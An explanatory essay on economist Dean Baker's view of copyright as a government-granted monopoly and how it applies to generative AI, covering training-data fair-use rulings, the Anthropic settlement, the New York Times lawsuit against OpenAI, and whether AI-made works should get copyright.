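# Dean Baker on generative AI, copyright and training data

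## Why does Dean Baker call copyright a government-granted monopoly?

Dean Baker, born in 1958, is an American economist who works mainly on macroeconomics. He and Mark Weisbrot started a think tank in Washington, D.C., the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR). Baker also writes Beat the Press, a blog about how the news media cover economics. In his book *Rigged* (2016), he argued that income had moved toward the rich in the United States over four decades because of policy choices, including patents and copyrights, and not because of technology or natural market forces. In March and April 2023, he applied this view to generative AI, software that learns patterns from a large body of existing works and then produces text, images, music or video.

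Copyright is the exclusive right to copy, sell and adapt a work for a limited time. It covers the particular words, notes or images, but anyone may use the ideas they express. The American doctrine of fair use allows some uses of a copyrighted work without permission or payment. Judges deciding whether a use is fair consider, among other things, its purpose, how much of the work the user took and how the use affects the market for the original.

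A copyright owner may object to the copying of a work to train generative AI, to an output that resembles the work, or to both. Developers collect training data, the works from which the model learns, and copy them onto their own machines. During training, the model predicts a missing piece of a work, such as the next word, and software adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. When a user later asks for a poem, the model computes a new text from those numbers. It does not normally look up the originals, though it can reproduce passages it has memorised. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* treats training separately from the question of whether AI-generated works get copyright themselves.

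Baker himself described the technology less precisely in CEPR's *Quick Thoughts on AI and Intellectual Property* (2023), writing that AI programs screen millions of documents, songs and pictures and "freely grab any portion that seems to fit the commands". That describes searching and pasting better than it describes a generative model. The mistake does little to weaken his economic argument, which is about how a society should pay for creative work.

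### What a price does to a song

Baker's argument starts from two standard ideas in economics. The first is that a product serves the public best when it sells at its marginal cost, the cost of making one more copy, which is close to zero for a digital file. The second is that if every copy is free, the people who make songs and books earn nothing from them, so fewer get made. Baker accepts the second idea without reservation. He wrote in the CEPR essay that a musician who spends eight hours a day bussing tables to pay the rent cannot fully develop a talent. Copyright gets the musician paid by letting the owner charge far more than the cost of copying, but that price keeps some listeners out.

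Suppose 1,000 people would like to hear a new song, and the most each would pay varies evenly from nothing to $2. Recording the song costs the musician $300 in time and studio fees, and each copy costs nothing to make. A price of $1 brings in the most money.

| | Free copies | Copyright, price of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 1,000 | 500 |
| Income for the musician | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit to listeners, after paying | $1,000 | $250 |
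| Benefit lost because people go without | $0 | $250 |

Economists call the lost $250 deadweight loss. Five hundred people would have enjoyed the song, serving them would have cost nothing, and nobody gains from their exclusion. The musician collects $200 more than the $300 needed to get the song recorded. That surplus is a rent, which means income above what is needed to get something produced.

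The free-copy column assumes that the song exists. A musician who expects no income will not spend $300 recording it, and then all 1,000 people go without. Copyright is clearly better than that. Baker's case depends on the public paying the $300 some other way, so that everyone can listen for free. Whether that is better than copyright depends on how much it costs to raise the money and whether anyone can tell which songs deserve it. Streaming also weakens the example, since subscribers can play one more song at no extra charge and the loss falls on people who do not subscribe.

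Baker estimated the loss in the fifth chapter of his book, *The Old Technology and Inequality Scam* (2016). Using estimates from New Zealand of how strongly buyers react to prices, he calculated that each dollar copyright adds to the price of recorded music costs consumers $1.22, including deadweight loss. For books, the figure was $1.39. Part of the extra dollar goes to promoters, marketing and profit. If creative workers receive 70 percent of it, he calculated, consumers lose $1.74 for every dollar that reaches a musician. For a 50 percent share, he gave a cost of "almost $2.00", but his method yields $2.44, so he understated his case.

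Baker often compares copyright to a tariff. In an Al Jazeera column excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *An artistic freedom voucher to replace copyright?*, he wrote that tariffs on cars or clothes rarely exceed 20 to 30 percent, whereas copyright accounts for the entire price of a film that would otherwise be free. The comparison works well for existing films but less well for future ones, because a foreign car gets built with or without the tariff, while a film may not get made without the revenue from copyright.

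Mossoff (2013), a legal scholar, complained in *Copyright, Property Rights, and the Free Market*, a post on the blog Truth on the Market, of a "cramped, reductionist view" that leads some libertarians and conservatives to disparage this property right as a monopoly. The complaint has some merit, since the owner of one song competes with the owners of millions of others, and few of them have much power over the market. Government involvement does not set copyright apart either, since governments also define and enforce title to land, and Baker himself insists that neither God nor nature supplies the rules of property. A song differs from a field because any number of people can use the song at once. Baker's argument depends on this difference and would be just as strong without the word "monopoly".

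### A power of Congress

Baker's legal argument rests on where copyright appears in the US Constitution. Article I, Section 8 lists the powers of Congress, including the power to give authors and inventors exclusive rights for limited times "to promote the progress of science and useful arts". In the CEPR essay, Baker pointed out that this clause stands beside the powers to tax and to declare war. Freedom of speech and of the press, by contrast, are individual rights in the Bill of Rights. He had been blunter in his 2018 lecture slides, *Is Intellectual Property the Root of all Evil?*: "it is not a right". If copyright is a tool for a public purpose, Congress may replace it with a better one.

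The history mostly supports Baker. English monarchs had granted monopolies to favourites, and according to Justia's *Origins and Scope of the Power*, the Framers had that experience in mind when they drafted the Constitution's Patent and Copyright Clause, so they restricted the power to grant monopolies with a time limit and a stated purpose. Baker's term is therefore at least as old as the clause. James Madison took a different view, writing in *The Federalist* No. 43 that Britain had recognised copyright as a right at common law, which is judge-made law. The Heritage Foundation's *Patent and Copyright Clause* explains that Madison was mistaken, because the House of Lords had decided the opposite in 1774. Some scholars still trace the system to natural rights; a Georgetown Law bibliography lists a 2007 article in which Mossoff argued that Americans of the founding era based patents on the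 labour theory of property.

Baker is right that the Constitution's copyright clause does not oblige Congress to keep copyright as it is, but the clause does not settle whether another tool would work better. Baker also acknowledged in 2016 that international agreements protecting copyright terms are a practical obstacle to change. He therefore proposed working around copyright with a parallel system of public funding, in which creative workers who take the money give up copyright for a time.

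### Longer, stronger and more unequal

In *The Artistic Freedom Voucher*, a briefing paper CEPR published on 5 November 2003, Baker described copyright as a "state-enforced monopoly" with origins in the feudal guilds. He argued that because digital technology had made copying costless, a system built on preventing copies was becoming more wasteful and more repressive. He proposed that public money directed by individuals could replace it.

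By 2016 Baker had added a claim about inequality. *The Old Technology and Inequality Scam* contains a history of the copyright term. Before the 1976 Copyright Act, a work had at most 56 years of protection, in two periods of 28. The 1976 law raised the maximum to 75 years, and a 1998 law raised it to 95. (Newer works by individual authors are protected for the author's life plus 70 years.) Congress applied both extensions to works already under copyright, which is hard to defend as an incentive because those works had already been created. Most authors did not gain from the extensions either. Baker cites William Landes and Richard Posner's finding that only 1.7 percent of the books published in 1930 were still in print in 2001.

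The chapter compares Kodak's fate with the protection given to record companies and film studios. Digital cameras destroyed the photographic film industry and tens of thousands of jobs, and nobody thought of blocking them. When digital copying threatened record companies and film studios, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which leads online platforms to remove material when a copyright owner complains. Baker argues that the people who wrote the laws, rather than technology, decided who won in both cases. He even calls upward redistribution "the purpose of the policy". His evidence shows the policy's effects and successful lobbying, but it doesn't establish that purpose, and a page later he describes the official rationale as a belief that stronger incentives would outweigh higher prices.

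In *Rigged*, Baker uses an imaginary counterfeiter to explain how rents at the top leave less for everyone else. The counterfeiter prints a billion dollars a year in perfect bills but produces nothing, so in an economy at full employment, whatever he buys comes out of what others could have had. He still looks like a benefactor because he hires builders and eats in expensive restaurants. Someone who is paid more than it takes to get the work done is like the counterfeiter, but only for the excess, such as the $200 in the song example.

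Baker's argument is less about copyright, as opposed to patents, than the usual phrase "patent and copyright monopolies" suggests. In 2016 he estimated that alternatives to both would save $435 billion a year. Music, video, books, newspapers, films and cable television account for about $72 billion of that, roughly a sixth, and drugs and medical equipment account for the rest. His 2018 slides put the savings on the same copyright-based products at about $164 billion, although his figure for spending on them had fallen from $243 billion to $215 billion. The estimated savings rose because he now assumed that spending on newspapers, films and cable would drop by 80 percent instead of 20 percent. Baker rightly called the 2016 numbers speculative.

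The same slides link 43.5 percent of the wealth of roughly the hundred richest Americans, wholly or partly, to intellectual property. That figure appears to count entire fortunes, so all of Bill Gates's wealth would be included, even any that came from Microsoft's early lead or from people's habit of using what everyone else uses.

Rotta (2024) provides a more independent test in *Intellectual Monopoly and Income Inequality in the United States, 1948–2021*. Rotta measured intellectual property's share of the country's fixed assets and estimated its long-run relation to income shares, controlling for union membership, trade and other influences. Intellectual property explained 23 percent of the rise in the share of the top tenth and lowered the share of the bottom half. Companies had passed much of their rent on to well-paid employees, which fits Baker's view that American inequality grew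 mainly through high wages. For the top 1 percent, however, Rotta attributed the rise to the decline of unions. This fits less well with Baker's habit of illustrating the claim with billionaires, although a study of US states that Rotta reviews, by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, did link patents to the top 1 percent. Rotta's measure also combines software and research with creative works, and it tracks the quantity of such assets, not the length or strictness of the law. It supports the general direction of Baker's claim but offers little evidence about copyright alone.

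Baker still views copyright as a government-granted monopoly. On 3 September 2026, in the Substack post *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, he listed longer and stronger patent and copyright laws among the policies "designed to redistribute income upward", along with bankruptcy rules that favour private equity. On 28 November, in *The Masses Against the Oligarchs*, he wrote that Gates and Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, would have far less money if the United States had made patent and copyright monopolies shorter and weaker. Both posts discuss AI, but he does not connect the claim to training data in either.

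### Does he reject intellectual property altogether?

Readers have disagreed about this since November 2008, when Baker debated corporate power in Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute. His opening essay, *Libertarians and Corporate Power* (2008), called copyrights and drug patents "extremely pernicious forms of government intervention" and asked why libertarians were not as bothered by them as he was. Timothy Lee, a Cato Institute scholar and a critic of the 1998 Act, replied that he could not agree "that all copyright and patent monopolies are illegitimate". Lee thought they could do what the Constitution intended if they were properly calibrated. Baker's answer, *On State Funding and Innovation* (2008), corrected Lee about the funding of drug research but did not address whether the monopolies were legitimate.

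The philosopher Roderick Long doubted that Lee had read Baker correctly. In *Owning Ideas Means Owning People*, Long noted that Baker had allowed for areas where patents might be effective, and said the view Lee was attacking was Long's own. Long argued that ownership exists to settle conflicts over use, and two people can think of the same theorem at once without getting in each other's way. Conflicts arise only over physical things, such as a sheet of paper or a mousetrap, and those already have owners. Anyone who claims to own the design of the mousetrap is therefore claiming control over other people's mousetraps. Long would reject copyright on these grounds even if it produced more art. He preferred to pay creators through contracts, patronage and organised boycotts of those who copy without paying.

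Baker found this interesting and asked whether it would raise enough money. In a reply on Cato Unbound (2008), he conceded that his voucher requires taxes and so is not entirely voluntary, but he thought it involved much less intervention than copyright. His last contribution, *Better Incentives for Research, Not Perfection* (2008), compared two amounts. The government was paying nearly $90 billion a year for prescription drugs at patent-protected prices, and he guessed that $30 to $40 billion in public funds could replace the industry's research. He asked Long which was better. Someone who thought patents wrong in principle would not need that comparison. Baker called the existing system a moral outrage as well as an economic one, but his complaint was about waste and about people struggling to pay for cheap drugs.

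Committed abolitionists noticed that Baker's position differs from theirs. C4SIF (2012), a libertarian site opposed to intellectual property, objected that Baker "is not even against copyright" and called his vouchers theft from taxpayers. A critic at the Mises Institute welcomed his hostility to copyright but rejected his premise that an unaided market would produce too little creative work. Baker himself cites studies that give this critic some support. They found no fall in the supply or quality of recorded music after file sharing spread. If this holds generally, it weakens the case for both copyright and spending public money on a replacement.

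In a 2020 piece for CEPR, Baker called the complete elimination of patents and copyrights "an extreme scenario", though a possible policy option. His position on AI is also milder than Long's premises would imply. If nobody can own a song, a developer may train a model on it whether or not the songwriter gets paid. Baker thinks the songwriter should be paid, and in the 2023 CEPR essay he wrote that the government should keep respecting the copyrights it has already granted, even where granting them was a bad idea.

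## Should AI be restricted to protect the works it is trained on?

On 13 March 2023, *The Washington Post* published *To protect human artistry from AI, new safeguards might be essential*, a column by T Bone Burnett, a musician and record producer, and Jonathan Taplin. They wrote that copyright law should protect artists from abuses but does not always do so, and that the answer might be "new laws and regulations governing AI". They also pointed to a pending Supreme Court case about Andy Warhol's use of a photograph of the musician Prince. Two months later the Court ruled against Warhol's foundation, and copyright owners now cite the ruling against AI companies.

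Baker answered on 21 March in a post for CEPR (2023), which the magazine CounterPunch ran under the title *Craziness on Copyright*. He called the fear that AI would recycle creative work without payment "a very realistic concern". File sharing had already cut sales of recorded music almost in half, or by close to 70 percent as a share of GDP, and he expected AI to cut them further. But he opposed adding copyright rules in response. He argued that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) already put large costs on websites and platforms, and that more rules would "almost by definition" increase the costs of a system that brings creative workers little money. He preferred to pay those workers through a tax credit.

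"Almost by definition" is too hasty, because the cost depends on the rule. Publishing a list of training data would cost a developer fairly little, while getting permission for each of several million works would cost a great deal. Baker did not estimate the cost of any particular rule. His evidence concerns the existing system, and most of it is in his April essay.

### What copyright pays songwriters

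Baker took his income figures from ASCAP, an American society that collects fees from radio stations, streaming services, concert halls and others for public performances of its members' songs. According to the April CEPR essay, ASCAP took in $1,335 million in 2021 and had 900,000 members. That is an average of $1,483 per member, or about $1,335 after ASCAP keeps its 10 percent. Because a few hits earn most of the money, Baker thought many members received less than $100 a year, and he was probably right.

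But these figures cover only part of what copyright pays. ASCAP does not handle sales of recordings or the fees that film-makers pay to use a song, and its members include music publishers as well as songwriters. Its collections equal about half of one percent of Baker's 2016 estimate of American spending on copyright-based products, which was $243 billion a year. The low average is also weak evidence about enforcement, because most songs have few listeners and any system that pays by popularity will pay their writers little.

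Baker estimated that copyright-related costs come to around 25 percent of creative workers' income from copyright. Suppose a radio station pays $100. ASCAP keeps $10 and passes on $90. If lawyers take a tenth of that, the songwriter keeps $81. The costs total $19, which is 19 percent of what the station paid and 23 percent of what the songwriter keeps. Baker's figure is a reasonable rounding of the second percentage, but he only supposed that lawyers take a tenth and gave no source. Without the lawyers, the cost falls to 11 percent of what the songwriter keeps. Part of ASCAP's share pays for working out whose songs people played and sending out the money, and any scheme that pays hundreds of thousands of artists would have similar costs.

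### A $40 loss and a $150,000 penalty

Baker's evidence on penalties is stronger. He put Spotify's payments at 0.3 to 0.5 cents per stream, so if someone posts a song without permission and 10,000 people play it, the loss is $30 to $50. The musician's own loss is usually smaller, because Spotify pays record companies and other owners. Instead of claiming that loss, the owner can ask for statutory damages, which require no proof of the actual loss. Section 504 of the US Copyright Act sets these damages for each work infringed, however many people hear it.

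| Award for one song | Amount | Multiple of a $40 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | $40 | 1 |
| Minimum against someone with no reason to suspect infringement | $200 | 5 |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | 19 |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | 750 |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | 3,750 |

Baker wrote that damages and legal fees could easily reach hundreds of times the actual loss. The statute allows them to reach thousands of times that loss, so he understated the worst case.

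Baker also left out Section 412, which makes the worst case much rarer. A copyright owner cannot get statutory damages or legal fees for infringement that began before the work was registered with the Copyright Office, unless the owner registered it within three months of publication. This weakens his example of a film-maker who finds an old photograph for a documentary on the Sixties and risks a lawsuit for more than the film could earn. If nobody had registered the photograph, the photographer's family could claim only their actual loss and whatever part of the film's profits came from the picture, and both would probably be small. The family could still ask a judge to stop the film's distribution, so the film-maker would have reason to be cautious even without the threat of statutory damages.

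Statutory damages also influence what platforms do under the DMCA. When a copyright owner gives notice that a user's post infringes, the platform can avoid paying damages by promptly removing the post. It gains almost nothing by keeping a lawful post up and could lose thousands of dollars by keeping an unlawful one, so it has good reason to remove both. Baker wrote that several analyses, which he did not name, had found that platforms remove too many posts, including some that were arguably fair use. He did not mention that a user can object, after which the platform may restore the post unless the owner sues. His main point does not depend on the analyses, because checking other people's posts costs money even when platforms make no mistakes. The point applies less well to training, because developers train on their own machines and are far fewer than the people who post songs.

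Baker would keep existing copyrights but end statutory damages. If a neighbour's SUV knocks over a fence, he wrote, the owner can sue only for the cost of the repair. But much copying goes unnoticed, unlike a broken fence. If owners catch one copier in 20, and each copier saves $40, a court has to award $800 against the one who gets caught to make copying unprofitable, which is close to the statutory minimum of $750. The same reasoning does not justify an award of $30,000 for one song with 10,000 plays.

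Baker observed that no one would sue over $40. Ending statutory damages would therefore leave small infringements with almost no legal consequence, unless Congress created a cheaper way to bring such claims. He thought it would be "a great outcome" if the change made copyright less attractive than his tax credit. This view is hard to reconcile with his principle that the government should respect copyrights it has already granted.

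### Grabbing and learning

Baker is partly right that AI programs grab portions of works, because models sometimes reproduce memorised passages. This is most likely when a passage appeared many times in the training data, the model is large and the user supplies the opening words. A famous poem is therefore more likely to be reproduced than an obscure blog post.

Baker complained that creators get nothing "even if a large portion of their work" appears in the AI's output. In that case, the copyright owner can already sue for infringement without a new law or legal theory. The harder case is a model that has learned from a novel but never repeats a sentence of it.

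His description fits newer chatbots better, because many of them search the web, fetch pages and use the text in their answers. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told a New York court that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

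### The fair-use rulings

Baker does not ask in either essay whether training is fair use. If it is, only a new law could make developers pay for training, and Baker opposed new laws of that kind. If it is not, existing copyright law already restricts AI, and respecting existing copyrights means accepting that restriction. Baker has no known comments on the training lawsuits, so the rulings can only be compared with a view he set out before any of them.

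Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for developers in June 2025. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. William Alsup held that training on books was fair use because the model learned from them to produce something different, but he treated Anthropic's library of pirated copies as a separate matter. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of harm to their market, though he thought authors with better evidence would often win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes that each decision was confined to the facts before the judge.

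Chhabria suggested that authors try to prove market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can produce thousands of new ones, which may take sales from the originals without copying a line. Alsup rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well creates more competition for authors.

Chhabria's market dilution theory would treat competition from AI-generated works as a reason to restrict copying for training. This fits poorly with Baker's premises. Copyright has never protected a novelist from other people's novels, and a critic of monopoly should welcome low-priced competition. But Baker also believes that society gets too little creative work when nobody pays for it, and competition from AI could make that worse. His premises point toward leaving the copying unrestricted and paying creators some other way.

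The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Thomson Reuters, which runs the legal database Westlaw, had sued Ross Intelligence for using its headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to train a rival search engine. The Third Circuit in Philadelphia upheld the judgment against Ross on 29 September 2026. Ross's product found court opinions and did not write anything, and the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross's product also competed directly with Westlaw, whereas most chatbots do not compete directly with most novels. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises how the court handled merger, the rule that copyright does not cover wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

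Ross shut down its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). No judge rejected its fair-use defence until years later. This is good evidence for Baker's claim that copyright enforcement is expensive, and the expense falls hardest on small companies. The volume of litigation also supports this. Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026) counted more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies by June 2026, most of them over copyright, and Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) counted eight new AI copyright suits in that month alone.

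### The Anthropic settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books, and the company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of them. The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) adds that she also rejected objections that the lawyers were getting too much.

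The money is compensation for piracy and does not set a price for training. Alsup had found that Anthropic could lawfully train on books but had wrongfully taken millions of them from pirate websites. Under his ruling, a company that bought and scanned the same books would have owed their authors nothing. The agreement settles only past conduct and leaves authors free to sue over what Claude writes.

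Even so, the settlement is a problem for Baker's claim that copyright brings in little. One lawsuit produced more money than ASCAP collected in 2021, and the payment for a single book is about twice ASCAP's yearly average per member. The comparison makes copyright look somewhat more lucrative than it is, because the settlement is a one-time payment, many authors must share it with their publishers, and the lawyers' fees come out of it.

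Statutory damages made a settlement of this size possible. The class included only books whose owners had registered them in time, which helps explain why it covers 482,000 books when Anthropic had downloaded millions. The payment per book is about four times the statutory minimum. If a jury had found the infringement wilful, it could have awarded up to $150,000 a book, or $72 billion. Baker's rule would have required the authors to prove their actual losses. If each pirated copy replaced one $20 sale, the total would have been less than $10 million, plus any profits they could trace to the piracy. Baker could fairly reply that $72 billion bears no relation to the harm, but his proposal offers nothing between that and $10 million, which would hardly deter a company that can raise billions.

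### *The New York Times* v. OpenAI

In the most closely watched case, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 the courts combined its suit with about a dozen others before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the companies say their models learn from works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers say this is unlicensed copying that yields competing products. Both sides have asked Stein to rule without a trial, but he had not ruled by mid-November 2026.

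Baker's worry about statutory damages looks reasonable given the sums at stake. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. If every work qualified for a separate award, the minimum would be $8.1 billion, even without proof that any reader had cancelled a subscription. The actual figure could be much lower, because many articles may lack timely registration and the law treats a compilation as one work.

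Proof of actual harm is hard to find. In October, Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones, after OpenAI's lawyers argued that its author had not disclosed a funding conflict. The author denies the conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose striking the study (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus Briefs*).

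The Justice Department filed a statement on 4 September urging Stein to find that training is fair use. Of the 52 outside briefs that Albanese counted, 26 supported the plaintiffs, 18 supported the companies and eight were neutral. The Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz joined a brief for the plaintiffs, even though he had criticised intellectual property rules in a 2017 paper with Baker.

### Consent and licences

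Copyright owners argue that developers should get permission and pay to train on their works, and that developers are able to do so. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents owners, says in its brief to Stein that "robust licensing markets" for training already exist. It cites agreements between OpenAI and the Associated Press, Amazon and *The New York Times*, and Universal Music and Stability AI, among others. Publishers' associations argue in their own brief that a broad reading of fair use replaces "negotiated exchange with uncompensated use" and transfers value to companies that took none of the risk of producing the works.

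Existing deals show that licensing is practical for large collections, but they are weaker evidence that the law requires it. A lost licence fee counts as harm only if the owner had the right to charge for the use, and the courts are trying to decide whether owners have that right. Alsup and Chhabria both declined to count lost fees for training. Some scholars would settle the matter by legislation. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, ask whether creators will share in the value their work adds to AI, and explore a separate "learnright" over the use of works for training. Such a right is close to what Burnett and Taplin wanted.

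The EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief on OpenAI's side, replies that requiring permission would limit competition to companies that own large collections or can afford access to them. *ARTificial*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, makes a broader argument, close to Baker's, that stretching copyright to deal with AI could damage fair use and discourage activity across the internet, and that enforcement favours those with more money.

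Copyhype, a blog that defends copyright, answers that fair use has not made training data cheap either. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying and scanning books to build a collection its rivals would not have, and few new companies can afford to do the same. The blog also cites law professor Jonathan Barnett, who argues that without property rights nobody can put a price on the material AI developers use.

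On Baker's premises, policy should not aim to put a price on training with works that already exist. Training on a novel does not use it up, so a fee that keeps a small developer from using it causes the same kind of loss as a price that keeps a listener from hearing a song. That reasoning does not cover novels that have yet to be written, whose authors need an income. Licences can provide one now, whereas Congress would first have to pass Baker's tax credit. But the licensing agreements that the Copyright Alliance lists are with news organisations, record companies, a photo library and a university press. How much of the money reaches writers and musicians depends on their contracts with those organisations.

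## Should AI-made works get copyright, and will AI shrink copyright income?

If nobody owns an AI-made song, anyone may copy, sell or give it away, and it competes with songs whose owners charge. The law on AI output therefore affects how much human creators can earn from their copyrights. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), a report from the Copyright Office's chief economist, covers both subjects in one chapter.

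Baker does not appear to have said whether AI output should get copyright. His March and April 2023 essays do not address the question, and he seems not to have written about the copyright side of that year's Hollywood strikes. His closest comment, in the April essay for CEPR, was about credit rather than ownership. He suggested that an AI-produced work might acknowledge the works it drew on, much as a scholarly article lists references, and thought this could be "very easily programmed". It would be hard in practice, because a model's output depends very slightly on each of millions of works, while a scholar draws on a few dozen books.

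He has been clearer about the software itself. In *AI, Job Loss, and Productivity Growth* (2023), he argued that without strong patent and copyright monopolies in AI, the technology would be cheap and its gains would not go to "a relatively small group of Bill Gates types". An undated post, *New York Times Demands Caricatures in Talking About AI*, suggests that the government pay for AI research if everything stays open. But making AI models free would not determine who owns the songs people make with them.

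Baker's premises suggest that AI-made works should not get copyright, although he has not drawn that conclusion himself. He accepts the cost of copyright only as a way to pay people for creative work, and software does not need to be paid. Suppose an AI program can make the song in the earlier example for $1 of computing instead of $300. With copyright, the owner would still charge $1 a copy, collect $500 and shut out 500 listeners. Nearly all of the $500 would be rent. Without copyright, the song would probably still exist, because someone who wanted to hear it could pay the $1 to make it.

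Goldstein and Salib (2025) reach this conclusion directly in *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence*. They put the cost of one more AI-generated poem at roughly a cent and argue that works this cheap need no protection from competition. They allow for exceptions, since a system working on a very hard problem can use thousands of dollars of computing. Baker's premises count against a monopoly on what the machine adds, but his case for paying creative workers still covers the labour of someone who spends months directing an AI-made film, choosing among thousands of shots and cutting them together.

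### What the law protects

American law similarly requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine and tried to register a picture it had made. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, he listed the machine as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal judge upheld the refusal. On 18 March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington did the same. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) reports that the court read the Copyright Act as "making humanity a necessary condition for authorship". The Act measures the length of protection by the author's life and gives rights to the author's heirs, and neither provision makes sense for a machine.

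The judges did not decide whether creating the machine made Thaler the author, because he had waived that argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary, predicts that the human authorship requirement will have a "thin" practical effect because applicants can name the person who used the AI.

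The Copyright Office had already made that harder. In a January 2025 report, it concluded that prompts alone do not make the user an author under current technology, even when they are long and detailed. A prompt describes what the user wants, but the system decides how to express it, and the same prompt can produce quite different pictures. The user can own:

- their own work where it remains visible in the output, such as a drawing they uploaded for the system to colour
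- a creative selection or arrangement of AI-made material
- creative changes they make to the output

The Office had applied this approach in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-made pictures. It protected the text and the arrangement of the pages, but not the individual pictures. The Office saw no need for new legislation.

The Office's view of prompts does not bind the courts. Jason Allen sued after the Office refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a prize-winning picture for which he had written at least 624 prompts. As of April 2026, no court had decided how much AI material a work can contain before it loses protection. Britain's 1988 copyright act, by contrast, gave 50 years of protection to computer-generated works with no human author.

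### Does the rule help writers against studios?

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, welcomed the decision in *Supreme Court saves artists from AI*, on his blog Pluralistic. He argues that a studio makes money from a film because nobody else may sell copies. If AI makes the film, anyone may sell copies, so a studio that wants exclusive rights has to pay people to do creative work.

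Doctorow thinks keeping AI output in the public domain helps creative workers more than a new right to charge for AI training would. A handful of companies dominate publishing, film and recorded music, and they could make every writer and musician sign the new right over to them. He compares giving these workers more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bullies will also take. But no writer can sign away the public-domain status of AI output, because it doesn't belong to any writer.

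The usual objection is that a studio could have AI write a script and then pay a writer a small fee to polish it. Doctorow answers that copyright would cover only the writer's changes. He is right about the law, but the rest of the script would be less exposed to copying than he suggests. A rival would have to find out which lines the AI wrote, and studios do not publish this. If the rival guessed wrong, it could owe statutory damages of up to $150,000.

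The studio would also still own the film. Shakespeare's *Hamlet* is in the public domain, but a new film of it gets copyright because the direction, camerawork and editing are original. A rival could shoot another film using the AI-written dialogue, but it could not sell copies of the first one. Doctorow accepts a similar result for visual effects in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Gans and Doctorow on AI Copyright* (2025). He says that if an editor uses AI to change the eyelines of 200 extras, the altered eyes are in the public domain but "the movie stays copyrighted". By the same reasoning, a studio could replace a screenwriter with AI and keep its copyright in the film.

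Doctorow's argument works best for a product that is almost entirely AI-made and that a company hopes to sell for decades, such as an animated series. It works poorly for an advertisement or a picture on a company website, because the buyer hardly cares if someone copies it. Subscriptions weaken the argument further. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to write poems for one or two readers each, with a monthly fee covering the cost, and poems with so few readers don't need copyright.

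Screenwriters have firmer protection in their union contract. Doctorow notes that after the 2023 strike they kept the right to use AI, but the studios could not force them to use it. That protection depends on the union's strength, not on who owns the output.

Granting copyright in AI-made works would probably be worse for writers, because a studio that could own a fully AI-made film would have one less reason to hire people. The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy's *Initial Comments in Response to August 30, 2023 Notice of Inquiry* (2023) warned that property rights in AI-generated works would threaten the livelihoods of hundreds of thousands of authors.

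Denying copyright to AI-made works gives studios a reason to pay humans only because copyright in human work is valuable. If Congress shortened and weakened copyright, as Baker wants, studios would lose less by using AI, and the leverage Doctorow describes would shrink. Baker's tax credit would then have to replace some of that bargaining power as well as the royalties.

### Is copyright on "life support"?

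Baker's claim that file sharing had almost halved music sales came from Burnett and Taplin, but he himself added the figure of a nearly 70 percent fall relative to GDP. In the same CounterPunch essay, he called further declines from AI "virtually certain" and said copyright was "already on life support".

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, publishes yearly sales figures for the United States. The table shows them adjusted for consumer prices and compared with GDP.

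| Year | Sales | Sales in 2024 dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 (peak before file sharing) | $14.6 billion | $27.5 billion | 0.15% |
| 2014 | about $7 billion | about $9 billion | 0.04% |
| 2022 | $15.9 billion | $17.0 billion | 0.06% |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion | $17.7 billion | 0.06% |

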